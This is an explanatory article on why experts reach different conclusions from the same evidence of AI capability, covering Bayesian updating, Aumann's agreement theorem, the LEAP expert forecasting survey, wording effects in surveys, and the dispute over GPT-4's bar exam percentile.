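# Why experts disagree about the same evidence of AI capability

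## What it means to disagree about the same result

Experts on artificial intelligence (AI) often draw opposite conclusions about what AI systems can do from the same result, such as a test score, a solved research problem or a workplace trial. They can disagree even when everyone accepts that the result is real. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians accept OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow as correct but say it has taught them very little. More data settles some of these disagreements, but others persist among people who have read the same papers and respect one another's judgment.

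Capability evidence means any observation that people use to judge what an AI system can do. The term already has some use in the field. For instance, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) adopts a description of AI testing as the gathering of capability evidence. Disagreement here means any difference in confidence, following the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018). Two people therefore disagree about a claim if one is 60% sure of it and the other is 90% sure, even though both think it is probably true.

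### Four questions

A single AI result raises four questions:

1. What did the system do?
2. What ability does that show?
3. How reliably does the ability hold, and over how wide a range of tasks?
4. What follows for the future?

Experts can agree that an AI result is correct and still disagree about what it shows. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a claim by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom, Gowers and colleagues, 2026) presents a simplified version of the argument, along with a personal comment from each author. They agree that the disproof is valid but differ on the ability behind it. Arul Shankar concludes that current models "are capable of having original ingenious ideas" and can carry them through.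 Thomas Bloom was surprised by the result, but less so once he learned that the model had built a counterexample, and less again when he saw that the construction extended Erdős's own. He attributes the success to enormous patience combined with a command of existing technique.

How reliably the model can solve the problem is a separate question. The Understanding AI article *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* points to an OpenAI chart showing that it does so only about half the time, even with the largest budget for generating text. As for how widely AI has affected mathematics, Daniel Litt wrote in his comment that it had so far had minimal impact on his own areas, algebraic and arithmetic geometry, though he did not expect that to last.

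A person's answer to the second question need not determine their answer to the fourth. W. T. Gowers read the result cautiously, suggesting that perhaps AI has a distinct advantage only on certain styles of problem, but he bet that progress was not about to level off. The *Understanding AI* article starts from a similar reading of the ability but puts more weight on a period in which mathematicians and AI complement each other.

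Even the first question is sometimes open. Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* reports that after the summer of 2026, mathematicians asked whether AI had really solved the problems on its own. On Christmas morning 2025, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, an undergraduate posted what he believed was the first unaided solution by a language model to an Erdős problem. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem himself in 1977. That dispute ended quickly because someone could look up the answer, but disputes over the other three questions seldom end that way.

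Reynolds (2026) gives a reason for such disagreement in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*. An argument from a test score to a decision passes through several steps: from the score to an ability, from the ability to a product built on the model, from the product's output to the work after a human has reviewed it, and from that work to its consequences. Good evidence for each step does not guarantee that the whole argument holds, because one study may end with a different system, group of users or measure from the one the next study starts with. For example, vendors of legal research software advertised their tools as free of hallucinations (invented content) because of how they had built them. A later evaluation, with a design registered in advance, found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

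Reynolds also borrows a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far fits the claim that emeralds are green. It also fits the claim that emeralds are "grue", meaning green if first examined before a certain future date and blue if first examined later. Until that date, finding more green emeralds cannot show which claim is true. Similarly, a high score on a legal test fits both "the system reasons well about law" and "the system answers questions about legal texts that the test supplies". The two descriptions predict the same results on the test but different results when a lawyer asks for a memo that cites current cases.

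Differing definitions of capability add to the disagreement. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". That account makes the third question part of the second, and it means one success is not enough to show a capability. In everyday speech, one success is often enough to say "it can do this".

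There is some evidence that experts disagree mainly about causes and forecasts, rather than current facts. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) analysed what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about the risks of AI. They used language models to break each argument into premises of five types: current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. Then they paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for the root disagreements, those that would remain if the two speakers settled all the others. On the risk that AI could destroy humanity, current facts made up 38.6% of the premises but only 19.0% of the root disagreements. Causal claims made up 40.1% of the root disagreements and forecasts 25.7%, both well above their share of the premises.

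The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, one of the study's pairs, both treat extinction as unacceptable and agree on the current state of the technology. They disagree about whether new capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and whether a catastrophic failure would be recoverable. The study's speakers were all guests on one programme, and they talked about risk in general and seldom about a particular test. Language models did the sorting, and human coders validated a sample of thirty speakers. Despite these limits, the pattern fits the mathematicians' case, where the mathematicians agreed on the disproof.

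### Kinds of evidence and kinds of expert

Different forms of capability evidence bear on different questions. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. It yields a success rate, which is the number of successes divided by all attempts, including unreported ones. Bloom's website cataloguing Erdős's problems has become an informal benchmark, and Quanta Magazine reports that a Google DeepMind agent solved 9 of the 353 open problems it attempted there. A demonstration is a single striking success, such as the unit distance result. It can prove that something is possible, but the audience often can't know how many attempts failed.

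In a controlled trial, researchers compare people who work with an AI system with similar people who work without it, ideally after assigning them to the two groups at random. Trials are closer to real work than benchmarks are, but they take time, and the system may be out of date when the results appear. Records of use are even less controlled, because they cover what people do with AI outside any study. For example, hobbyists and undergraduates used publicly available chatbots to produce many of the early AI solutions to Erdős problems. None of these forms of evidence shows an ability directly. *Position* (2025) argues that even inferring an ability from a benchmark score depends on assumptions about what an ability is.

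Four groups of experts appear most often in these disputes. AI researchers know how developers train and test the systems, and those inside a company may know how many attempts a success took. Specialists in the tested field, such as mathematicians, lawyers or doctors, can tell a hard task from one that only looks hard. Economists study how new technology changes output, wages and employment, which also depend on other things. Superforecasters have a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. They may know little about AI or mathematics, but they have practice in putting probabilities on uncertain events.

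Which group to trust depends on the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists factors that make one person better placed than another to judge a claim, including the evidence the person has considered, relevant background knowledge, time spent and bias. Two people can differ on all of these and still be equally likely to be right, because an advantage on one factor can offset a weakness on another. Expertise can be narrow even within a single field. Gowers, who holds a Fields Medal, said he lacked the background in algebraic number theory to assess the unit distance disproof in detail. Litt knew the number theory but had little experience with the problem.

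### How the same result moves people by different amounts

Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, describes how confidence in a claim should change when new evidence arrives. It needs a prior, which is how probable someone thinks the claim is before seeing the evidence. It also needs two likelihoods: how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true, and how probable it would be if the claim were false. Dividing the first likelihood by the second gives the likelihood ratio. The rule is then

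odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

Two hypothetical mathematicians, Ines and Ruth, both give a probability of 20% to the claim that a certain AI system has broad research ability. A company then announces that the system has solved an open problem. Both think such an announcement would be 90% likely if the system has broad ability. If it doesn't, Ines thinks the announcement would be 10% likely, while Ruth says 60% because she assumes that the company tried many problems and announced only its success.

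For Ines the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, so her odds rise from 1:4 to 9:4, a probability of 69%. For Ruth the ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so her odds rise from 1:4 to 1.5:4, or 27%. They started with the same odds, saw the same announcement and followed the same rule, but their probabilities now differ by 42 percentage points.

Ruth's figure may look like stubbornness, but it follows from Ines's own number once there are enough attempts. If a system without broad ability has a 10% chance on each problem, and the company tries nine problems of similar difficulty, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%. (Nine attempts would also make a success almost certain for a system that does have broad ability. Correcting for that moves Ruth only from 27% to 29%.)

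More announcements of the same kind would not quickly bring Ines and Ruth together. If each new one carries the same likelihood ratio as before, a second success takes Ines to 95% and Ruth to 36%, so the gap grows. Ruth needs eleven such successes to reach 95%. Company records showing that it attempted only the one problem would bring them together at once, because Ruth would have no reason to keep her 60%. If she adopted Ines's 10%, she would also arrive at 69%. The number of attempts is therefore a crux, a question whose answer would change the mind of at least one side.

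It would not be a crux for everyone. A colleague, Omar, accepts Ines's likelihoods but gives the claim a prior of only 2%, perhaps because he has seen several earlier waves of excitement about AI fade. The same announcement raises his estimate to about 16%. The company's records would not change that estimate, since he already assumes that the success was a fair test. He and Ines disagree because they started with different priors.

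Gowers gives a real example in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. He misheard the first news and believed that the model had proved the conjecture. He spent the evening revising his view of the world, thinking that it might soon be all over for mathematicians. The next morning he was relieved to learn that the model had disproved it. Either result would have settled a famous problem, but he found it easier to imagine a system that still lacked essential mathematical abilities finding a counterexample, by trying many things and getting lucky, than finding a proof. In Bayesian terms, he thought a counterexample more probable than a proof if the claim of deep ability were false, so the counterexample had a smaller likelihood ratio. He added that he was not saying the model had actually been lucky.

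### Why disagreement should end, and why it does not

Bayes' rule allows two people to disagree after seeing different things, but it is harder to see why they should still disagree after they have talked. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge between them, then those probabilities are equal, even if the two base their views on quite different information.

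For two probabilities to be common knowledge, both people must know them, each must know that the other knows them, and so on without end. Aumann constructs a small example in which one person's probability is 1/2 and the other's is 1/3, even though each knows the other's number, because one of them is unsure what the other knows. If the two announce their numbers to each other and trust what they hear, the numbers become common knowledge.

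The proof starts from everything that is common knowledge between the two people. Given that knowledge, the first person must assign the event the same probability, q, whatever her private information turned out to be, because otherwise her probability would not be common knowledge. Averaging q over all those possibilities gives q, and that average is the probability of the event given only the common knowledge. The same reasoning applies to the second person's probability. If they share a prior, both averages are equal, so the two probabilities must match.

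Aumann illustrates the idea with a coin of unknown bias. Two people start out treating every possible bias as equally likely, and each privately tosses the coin once. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. The other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they exchange these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many times the other tossed the coin, one exchange may not be enough, because 2/3 could reflect one toss or four, and they then have to keep exchanging revised numbers until they agree. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, whom Econlib quotes on the theorem, similarly stress that another person's opinion is a powerful summary of everything that person knows.

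Real experts do disagree after talking, and Aumann considered why. The economist John Harsanyi had argued that people who have always received exactly the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann conceded that his theorem might count as evidence against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions do disagree, but he did not think the evidence was conclusive. Each person may believe that the other makes systematic errors, and the psychologist Amos Tversky had suggested to him that people may disregard information that is unpleasant or conflicts with what they already think.

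The theorem gives a list of possible reasons for a lasting disagreement. The two sides may have different priors. They may have different information that they have not fully exchanged, or whose source they do not trust. They may assign different likelihoods to the same evidence, as Ines and Ruth do. In Aumann's model, different likelihoods must come from different information or different priors, because the prior covers everything, including how many problems a company tries before it makes an announcement. They are listed separately here because experts argue about them directly. The two sides may also mean different things by the claim, so that their probabilities are for different events. Or at least one of them may be reasoning badly, through error or bias.

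The main explanations for disagreement about AI rely on different entries in that list:

| Explanation | Question it mainly concerns | Source of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Experts compare AI with different baselines, such as an average person or a top specialist | What ability the result shows | Different meanings of "good" |
| A benchmark score does not measure what it seems to | What ability the result shows | Different likelihoods of a high score without the ability |
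| One success and a success rate answer different questions | How reliably the ability holds | Different meanings of "can" |
| The public sees a selected set of successes | How reliably and widely the ability holds | Different information about failures, and different likelihoods where failures stay hidden |
| Experts agree on the result and differ on what matters | What follows | Different meanings of "important", and different values |
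| Experts start from different pictures of how the world changes | What follows for the future | Different priors |
| Interest and identity bend judgment | Any of the four | Error and bias |

Values fit the list least well because Aumann's theorem concerns beliefs about what is true, not what anyone should want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related distinction between disagreeing about what to believe and disagreeing about what to do. A doctor who cannot tell whether surgery or medication is better can suspend judgment, but she still has to decide what to do for the patient, and waiting is one of the options. Similarly, two experts could assign the same probabilities to everything an AI system might do and still disagree about whether to release it.

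## How widely experts disagree, as surveys measure it

Disputes over single results attract people with strong opinions, so they are a poor guide to how far experts in general disagree. In a survey, hundreds of experts can each answer the same question with a number. The most detailed such survey is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), started in June 2025 by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. Almost all of LEAP's questions are about the future, so the numbers mainly measure disagreement about what comes next. Panelists also explain their forecasts in writing, which shows how they interpret the progress so far.

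### The panel and how it makes forecasts

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three waves of the survey. The panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 who work on AI policy. The institute wanted the people policymakers would be most likely to consult, so it invited highly cited AI researchers and economists, authors of top-rated conference papers, contributors to leading AI models, staff of well-funded AI companies and researchers at policy institutes. Invitees could suggest others, and the institute asked them to name two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with.

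The institute's lists for the four fields held about 4,000 names, so most eligible experts are not on the panel, and those who joined may have unusual views. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement many of whose members worry about risks from AI, made up 28% of respondents but 14% of invitees. Staff of top AI labs made up 8% of respondents but 18% of invitees. When Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for such imbalances, the main results barely changed. However, reweighting cannot correct for differences of opinion between respondents and non-respondents who match on age, employer and affiliation, and such differences may remain.

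For a quantity such as a benchmark score, each panelist gives three numbers, called quantile forecasts. She thinks the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below her 25th percentile, a 50% chance of falling below her 50th percentile, or median, and a 75% chance of falling below her 75th percentile. The institute pays prizes for accuracy under a scoring rule that rewards honest answers. At the 25th percentile, the penalty for guessing too high is three times the penalty for guessing too low by the same amount. A panelist who reports her true 25th percentile expects to be too high a quarter of the time and too low three quarters of the time. The larger penalty for guessing too high offsets its lower probability, so she has no reason to shift her answer.

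The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same people in each wave, so it can track how their views change. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the institute first repeated a question in the eighth wave.

### Separating uncertainty from disagreement

In one LEAP question, experts forecast the share of US work hours in 2030 that would be done with help from generative AI. The median expert forecast was 18%. A quarter of the experts gave medians of 9% or less, and a quarter gave 30% or more. The typical expert's own 25th and 75th percentiles were about 9% and 28%, a range nearly as wide as the spread across the panel.

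Murphy and colleagues separate the two kinds of spread with the law of total variance. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If all the experts' forecasts go into one pool, then

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means.

The first term measures uncertainty and the second measures disagreement. Suppose Ana thinks a benchmark score will be either 20 or 40, with equal probability, and Ben thinks it will be either 40 or 60, also with equal probability. Ana's mean is 30, and both her outcomes lie 10 points from it, so her variance is 10² = 100. Ben's mean is 50, and his variance is also 100. The uncertainty term is the average of their variances, which is 100. Their means each lie 10 points from the overall mean of 40, so disagreement adds another 100, for a total of 200. Pooling the four equally likely outcomes (20, 40, 40 and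 60) gives the same total: (400 + 0 + 0 + 400) / 4 = 200.

In this example, uncertainty and disagreement each account for half of the variance. If Ana were sure of 30 and Ben were sure of 50, all of the variance would come from disagreement. If both thought that 20 and 60 were equally likely, the total variance would double to 400, but none of it would come from disagreement. A wide range of possible outcomes therefore does not by itself show that experts disagree.

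The LEAP experts' forecasts resemble Ana and Ben's. Across all the questions with quantile forecasts, 49% of the variance comes from the experts' own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between them. The experts therefore don't fit the picture of two confident camps, in which disagreement would account for nearly all of the variance. Knowing which expert made a forecast removes only about half of the variance. Among the 1,400 members of the public who took part, disagreement accounted for 63%.

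The 51% is an average across questions. Disagreement made up 35% of the variance for AI-assisted work hours in 2025, 47% for those hours in 2030, and 59% for the share of new US drug sales in 2027 that would come from drugs discovered with AI. The split also depends on an assumption about the extremes of each forecast. Panelists gave no numbers below their 25th percentile or above their 75th, so Murphy and colleagues estimated the extremes by fitting a smooth curve to each panelist's three numbers. Variance is sensitive to extremes, so the near-even split is best read as approximate.

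### Opposite conclusions from the same record

In the second wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000, offering $1 million for each solution. Mathematicians had solved only one of them by the time of the survey. Panelists gave the probability that AI would solve another, or substantially assist in solving it, by each of three dates. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts responded between 18 August and 15 September 2025. That was about a year before OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow, the subject of one of the problems.

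| By the end of | Bottom quarter of experts, at most | Median | Top quarter of experts, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% | 10% | 20% |
| 2030 | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 2040 | 30% | 60% | 81% |

For 2040, a tenth of the experts gave 15% or less and another tenth gave 95% or more. Even the gap between the lower and upper quartiles, 30% and 81%, is large. An expert at 30% has odds of 3:7, and an expert at 81% has odds of about 4:1. By Bayes' rule, moving from the first to the second would require evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10, slightly stronger than the announcement was for Ines in the earlier example.

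The written explanations show several sources of disagreement. Many experts with high forecasts relied on a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving one of the Millennium problems. Experts with low forecasts mostly ignored the statement or dismissed it as company talk. The two sides also drew different lessons from AI's gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. One side took the medals as evidence that AI's mathematical reasoning was improving fast. A mathematician on the other side replied that Olympiad problems take an afternoon and can be solved with known techniques, whereas a Millennium problem can take a whole career. In Bayesian terms, he thought the medals were almost as likely if AI would never solve a Millennium problem as if it would.

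Part of the spread had little to do with AI. The question counted assistance as substantial if most of a panel of five mathematicians agreed that the AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI. Experts with high forecasts tended to read "substantially assist" broadly, while those with low forecasts read it strictly. Several of the low forecasters also pointed out that the prize rules require at least two years between a solution's publication and an award, which they thought nearly ruled out the earlier dates. One expert capped his forecast at 60% because he doubted that the problems could be solved at all.

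Panelists differed more sharply in explaining their answers to another question, about the general speed of AI progress up to 2030. One noted that ChatGPT had come out in late 2022 and did not believe that the two and a half years since then justified expecting rapid progress over the next five. Another called the last three years of progress "qualitatively immense" and thought the next five could lead to highly autonomous systems. They looked at nearly the same period, and neither mentioned a fact that the other would deny, but they differed on how impressive the progress was and how far to extrapolate from it. Some panelists also disagreed about how much consensus there was. One called the rapid progress scenario "unhinged", while another believed there was "wide consensus on the rapid evolution of AI".

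Experts also extended the same trend in opposite ways when they forecast scores on FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished problems that can take mathematicians hours or days. One expert with a high forecast saw gains of about five percentage points every couple of months and expected them to speed up as scores approached 50%. Many with low forecasts thought the fastest progress was over and the curve was about to flatten. The scores up to that point were consistent with both views.

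Forecasters can also give similar numbers for different reasons, and a survey that collects only the numbers would miss that disagreement. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which covers the fourth wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, reports that panelists broadly agreed on where some of the economic figures were heading but disagreed about why. Some attributed high company valuations and the rush to build data centres to a bubble, while others thought better AI agents would let companies earn far more without hiring more people.

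### Which experts disagree with which

The first three waves of LEAP give little support to the common view that economists doubt AI's progress and people in AI companies believe in it. Murphy and colleagues took 68 forecasts in which one direction clearly meant faster progress and compared all six pairs of the four expert groups on each, making 408 comparisons. Of these, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference at the 5% threshold, where chance alone would produce about 20.

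The groups are small, so a single comparison could easily miss a real gap. For scale, when a randomly chosen expert is paired with a randomly chosen member of the public, the expert is more likely to predict faster progress than slower progress relative to the other person, by an average of 16 percentage points across the 68 forecasts. By a rough calculation, a comparison between two groups of 60 experts would miss a gap of that size about two times in three. But if every pair of groups had differed that much, about 130 of the 408 comparisons should still have detected it. The result is consistent with a moderate gap between one pair of groups, but not with large gaps among all four.

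The forecasts of the panel's 60 superforecasters were statistically indistinguishable from the experts' in 69% of cases. Where the two groups differed, the superforecasters usually expected less progress. For example, the median superforecaster expected self-driving cars to provide 8% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median expert expected 20%. Drug discovery was the one area where superforecasters were more optimistic.

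Leaders of AI companies expected much faster progress than the LEAP panel. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that by 2026 or 2027 AI systems would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". In August 2025 Elon Musk, who leads the AI company xAI, said an online commenter's estimate that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030 was about right. The median LEAP expert expected the number of US white-collar jobs to grow by 2% between the start of 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued.

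Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that the leaders' claims and the LEAP questions differ too much to compare directly. The leaders also made public predictions on topics they chose, while panelists answered set questions with prizes for accuracy. Still, differences in wording can't easily explain such a wide gap in expectations about jobs.

In these comparisons, most of the disagreement is between people in the same field, who share much of their training and reading. This rules out field as the main explanation of expert disagreement. If economists as a group saw obstacles that computer scientists missed, or computer scientists understood a trend that economists did not, one group's forecasts would differ greatly from the other's. Economists could still differ from computer scientists about how a given level of AI capability would affect the economy, which is the subject of a separate study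 of economists.

The results are weaker evidence about whether working for an AI company makes people optimistic. Only 20 of the 76 industry panelists worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and several panelists skipped questions on which they had inside information. The people who knew most about unreleased systems may therefore be missing from the forecasts where that knowledge was most relevant.

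### How the wording of a question moves the answers

Two experts can also seem to disagree because they answered different questions. The best evidence for this comes from an older and larger survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, in which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the results in October 2025, but the answers date from October 2023, so the forecasts are dated. The survey remains useful because Grace and colleagues randomly varied the wording of the questions.

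For each milestone, half of the researchers were given fixed years and estimated the probability that AI would reach the milestone by then. The other half estimated how many years it would take for that probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. One milestone was "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers given fixed years put a 50% chance of it 34 years away, while those given fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. Because the question forms were assigned at random, the gap almost certainly comes from the wording, and two researchers whose dates were 17 years apart could have held the same opinion.

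An even larger gap appeared between tasks and occupations. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform humans at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that every occupation would be fully automatable by 2116. Doing a job is a task or a collection of tasks, so the second milestone should arrive with the first or soon after. Grace and colleagues found gaps of more than sixty years in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and they do not know the cause. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about all occupations, researchers had to consider particular jobs, including surgeon, and name one that would be among the last to be automated. They may also have thought that an occupation involves more than its tasks.

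Grace and colleagues say such wording effects are a reason to doubt the accuracy of even the average answer to any one question. They cite an extreme case in which college graduates gave answers nearly a million times apart when asked about the risk of human extinction from AI in two different ways, although AI researchers may be less affected by wording. Wording that shifts everyone's answers in the same direction can't explain why people who read the same question disagree. But these shifts suggest that many experts have no settled number in mind, and they make forecasts from differently worded surveys hard to compare.

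LEAP states in advance how it will settle most questions, which reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. The institute dropped one question, about the use of AI teaching tools in US schools, because panelists had read it in opposite ways.

### The three-scenario question

LEAP's most quoted result also had a wording problem. The institute described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. Under "slow progress", AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher with occasional human help. Under "moderate progress", it can do almost all freelance software jobs of up to five days. Under "rapid progress", it can match or surpass the best human minds, write a prize-worthy novel and do years of research in days, weeks or months. The first version of the report stated that the average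 expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

Those figures are panelists' forecasts of what percentage of the LEAP panel would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030, not the chances they gave each scenario. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows why the two can differ. In an example adapted from that post, a panelist thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it does not. Her best forecast of the panel's vote is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%, well above her own probability. Nor can readers work out a panelist's probability from her forecast of the vote alone. Someone who forecasts 50% may think rapid progress is as likely as not and trust the panel to recognise it, or may think the panel will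 choose at random whatever happens.

Nobody knows which question the panelists answered. The scenario descriptions ran to more than three pages with no reminder of the question at the end, and at least one superforecaster admitted to misreading it. The institute corrected the report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the design by arguing that it can check a forecast of the panel's vote in 2030, whereas people may still disagree then about which scenario came true. It also argued that the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings, since each rests on several pieces of evidence. titotal found both points reasonable but would also have asked for the experts' own probabilities. The correction removes one piece of support for the comparison with company leaders but does not affect the forecast about jobs.

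Critics also objected to the choice of scenarios. Panelists could not answer "none of these", so anyone who expected less progress than the slow scenario described had to count that outcome as slow. This was a legitimate answer, because Murphy and colleagues had told panelists to pick the best overall match, but it means that a forecast of "slow" does not show that the panelist expected robots to load dishwashers. Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the error about probabilities, also argued that such an ambitious lowest option could pull everyone's answers upward. In a comment on titotal's post, Bouchard put the chance of AI reaching the slow scenario's capabilities by the end of 2030 at well under 1 in 1,000. One of the report's authors had already replied to an earlier version of this objection that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived.

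## The view that experts compare AI with different baselines

The wording of a survey question can move experts' forecasts by decades, and people word everyday claims about AI far more loosely. Someone who calls an AI system "good at law" is comparing it with a baseline, perhaps a law student, a practising lawyer or last year's system, but seldom says which. A listener with a different baseline in mind will hear a different claim and may object to something the speaker never meant.

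If this view is right, many disputes about AI involve no disagreement about the evidence. Experts can judge a score of 70% as good or bad only by comparing it with another score. These disputes should therefore end, or at least shrink, once both sides name their baselines.

### The common baselines

Suppose an AI system answers 70 of 100 questions correctly on a test about income tax. All the figures in this example are invented.

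| Baseline | Score on the same test | How the AI system's 70 compares |
|---|---|---|
| Average adult | 50 | Higher than 91 adults in 100 |
| Typical tax adviser | 80 | Lower than 89 advisers in 100 |
| Best specialist in the country | 97 | Far lower |
| Average adult with a search engine and a whole day | 75 | Slightly lower |
| Last year's AI system | 35 | Twice as high |
| Error-free work | 100 | 30 mistakes |

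A newspaper could report that the system beats nine people in ten, and a tax adviser could reply that it is worse than nearly all her colleagues. Both would be correct. The comparison can also include cost and time. If the system takes two minutes and costs $1, while an adviser takes three hours and charges $300, someone who could never afford the adviser may find a score of 70 very useful, but someone facing a large fine for a mistake may not.

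Researchers also use different human baselines. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, contrast two of them. An earlier attempt to define general intelligence in AI used a well-educated individual, whereas their own index of freelance work uses the combined skills of many kinds of specialist. No single person has all those skills, which include architecture, animation and arranging music. An AI system could therefore fall well short of the combined standard and still handle a wider range of work than any one freelancer.

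Many benchmarks do not use a human standard. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmark designers often set the difficulty to show progress over earlier AI systems, not to compare AI with people. A jump from 10% to 40% on such a test is a large gain over the previous system, but it does not show how a person would score.

Error-free work is the strictest baseline. Vendors of legal research software adopted it when they advertised their tools as free of hallucinations. Tests can also move closer to this baseline by giving no credit for partly finished tasks. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long computer tasks, the best agent scored 54.8% with partial credit but 20.6% without it, according to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026).

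### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for US lawyers, with a score in the top 10% of test takers. Newer models overtook GPT-4 long ago, but the dispute over that ranking is still an unusually clear example of experts using different baselines, because the same score led to very different rankings.

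GPT-4's reported score on the Uniform Bar Exam was 298 out of 400. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, began by accepting that score and asking which test-takers OpenAI had compared it with. OpenAI had cited no source for the percentile it reported, and the organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles. OpenAI's figure is consistent with a chart for the February 2019 exam in Illinois, on which a score of 300 was at the 90th percentile. But most people who take the February exam have already failed in July. In February 2021, for example, Illinois had 426 repeat takers and 284 first-time takers.

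Martínez then ranked GPT-4 against other groups:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test takers | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July test takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

He had to estimate the last two rows because nobody publishes the distribution of first-time scores. He started from the official first-time average on the multiple-choice half, 143.8, and doubled it to 287.6 because examiners scale the essays to match. He then assumed that scores follow a bell curve and worked out its width from the pass rate in New York. On that curve, 62% of first-time takers score below GPT-4, and 31% score below 270, the most common pass mark. Removing those who failed leaves 69% of the group. The people who passed but scored below GPT-4 make up 62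 − 31 = 31% of the original group, and 31/69 is about 45%. (The paper's abstract gives 48%.)

The best comparison group depends on the question. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* quotes Martínez as favouring first-time takers in general, or people who passed if the percentile is meant to show how GPT-4 compares with an actual lawyer. The same result looks better when compared with a pass mark or the previous model. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* notes that the score, 297, clears even Arizona's high pass mark of 273. GPT-3.5, the previous model, ranked around the 2nd percentile of first-time takers, so GPT-4 improved by about 60 percentile points.

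GPT-4's bar exam result can look more impressive when compared with people's on time, and less impressive when compared on tools. GPT-4 finished in six minutes, according to Alexander (2024), in *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, while people get twelve hours. But people sit the exam without books, and Martínez argues that GPT-4 effectively took it with books open, because it had learned from such a large body of text.

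Naming the comparison group did not end the dispute. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the original researchers reject Martínez's conclusion. Martínez also doubted the essay score, because the graders were lawyers who reported no training in bar exam grading, used no formal rubric and did not at first grade blind. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score almost exactly, with 75.6% of answers correct against the original 75.7%.

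His results also depended on how he asked the questions. GPT-4 answered 70.9% of the multiple-choice questions correctly with a bare request and 79.5% with detailed instructions and worked examples. The improvement raised it from the 48th percentile to the 82nd among people who passed. Changing the instructions can therefore matter about as much as changing the comparison group.

Better reporting would at least have shown everyone which comparison OpenAI was making. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI systems' knowledge of chemistry and biology, recommends that developers who use a human baseline state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, and how their test differed from the AI system's. It also recommends that developers with no human baseline explain why and offer another point of reference.

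A follow-up, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), checked reports from three leading AI developers against the standard. All three included several of the recommended details about their tests, but many others appeared inconsistently and a few appeared in none of the reports.

### The Remote Labor Index

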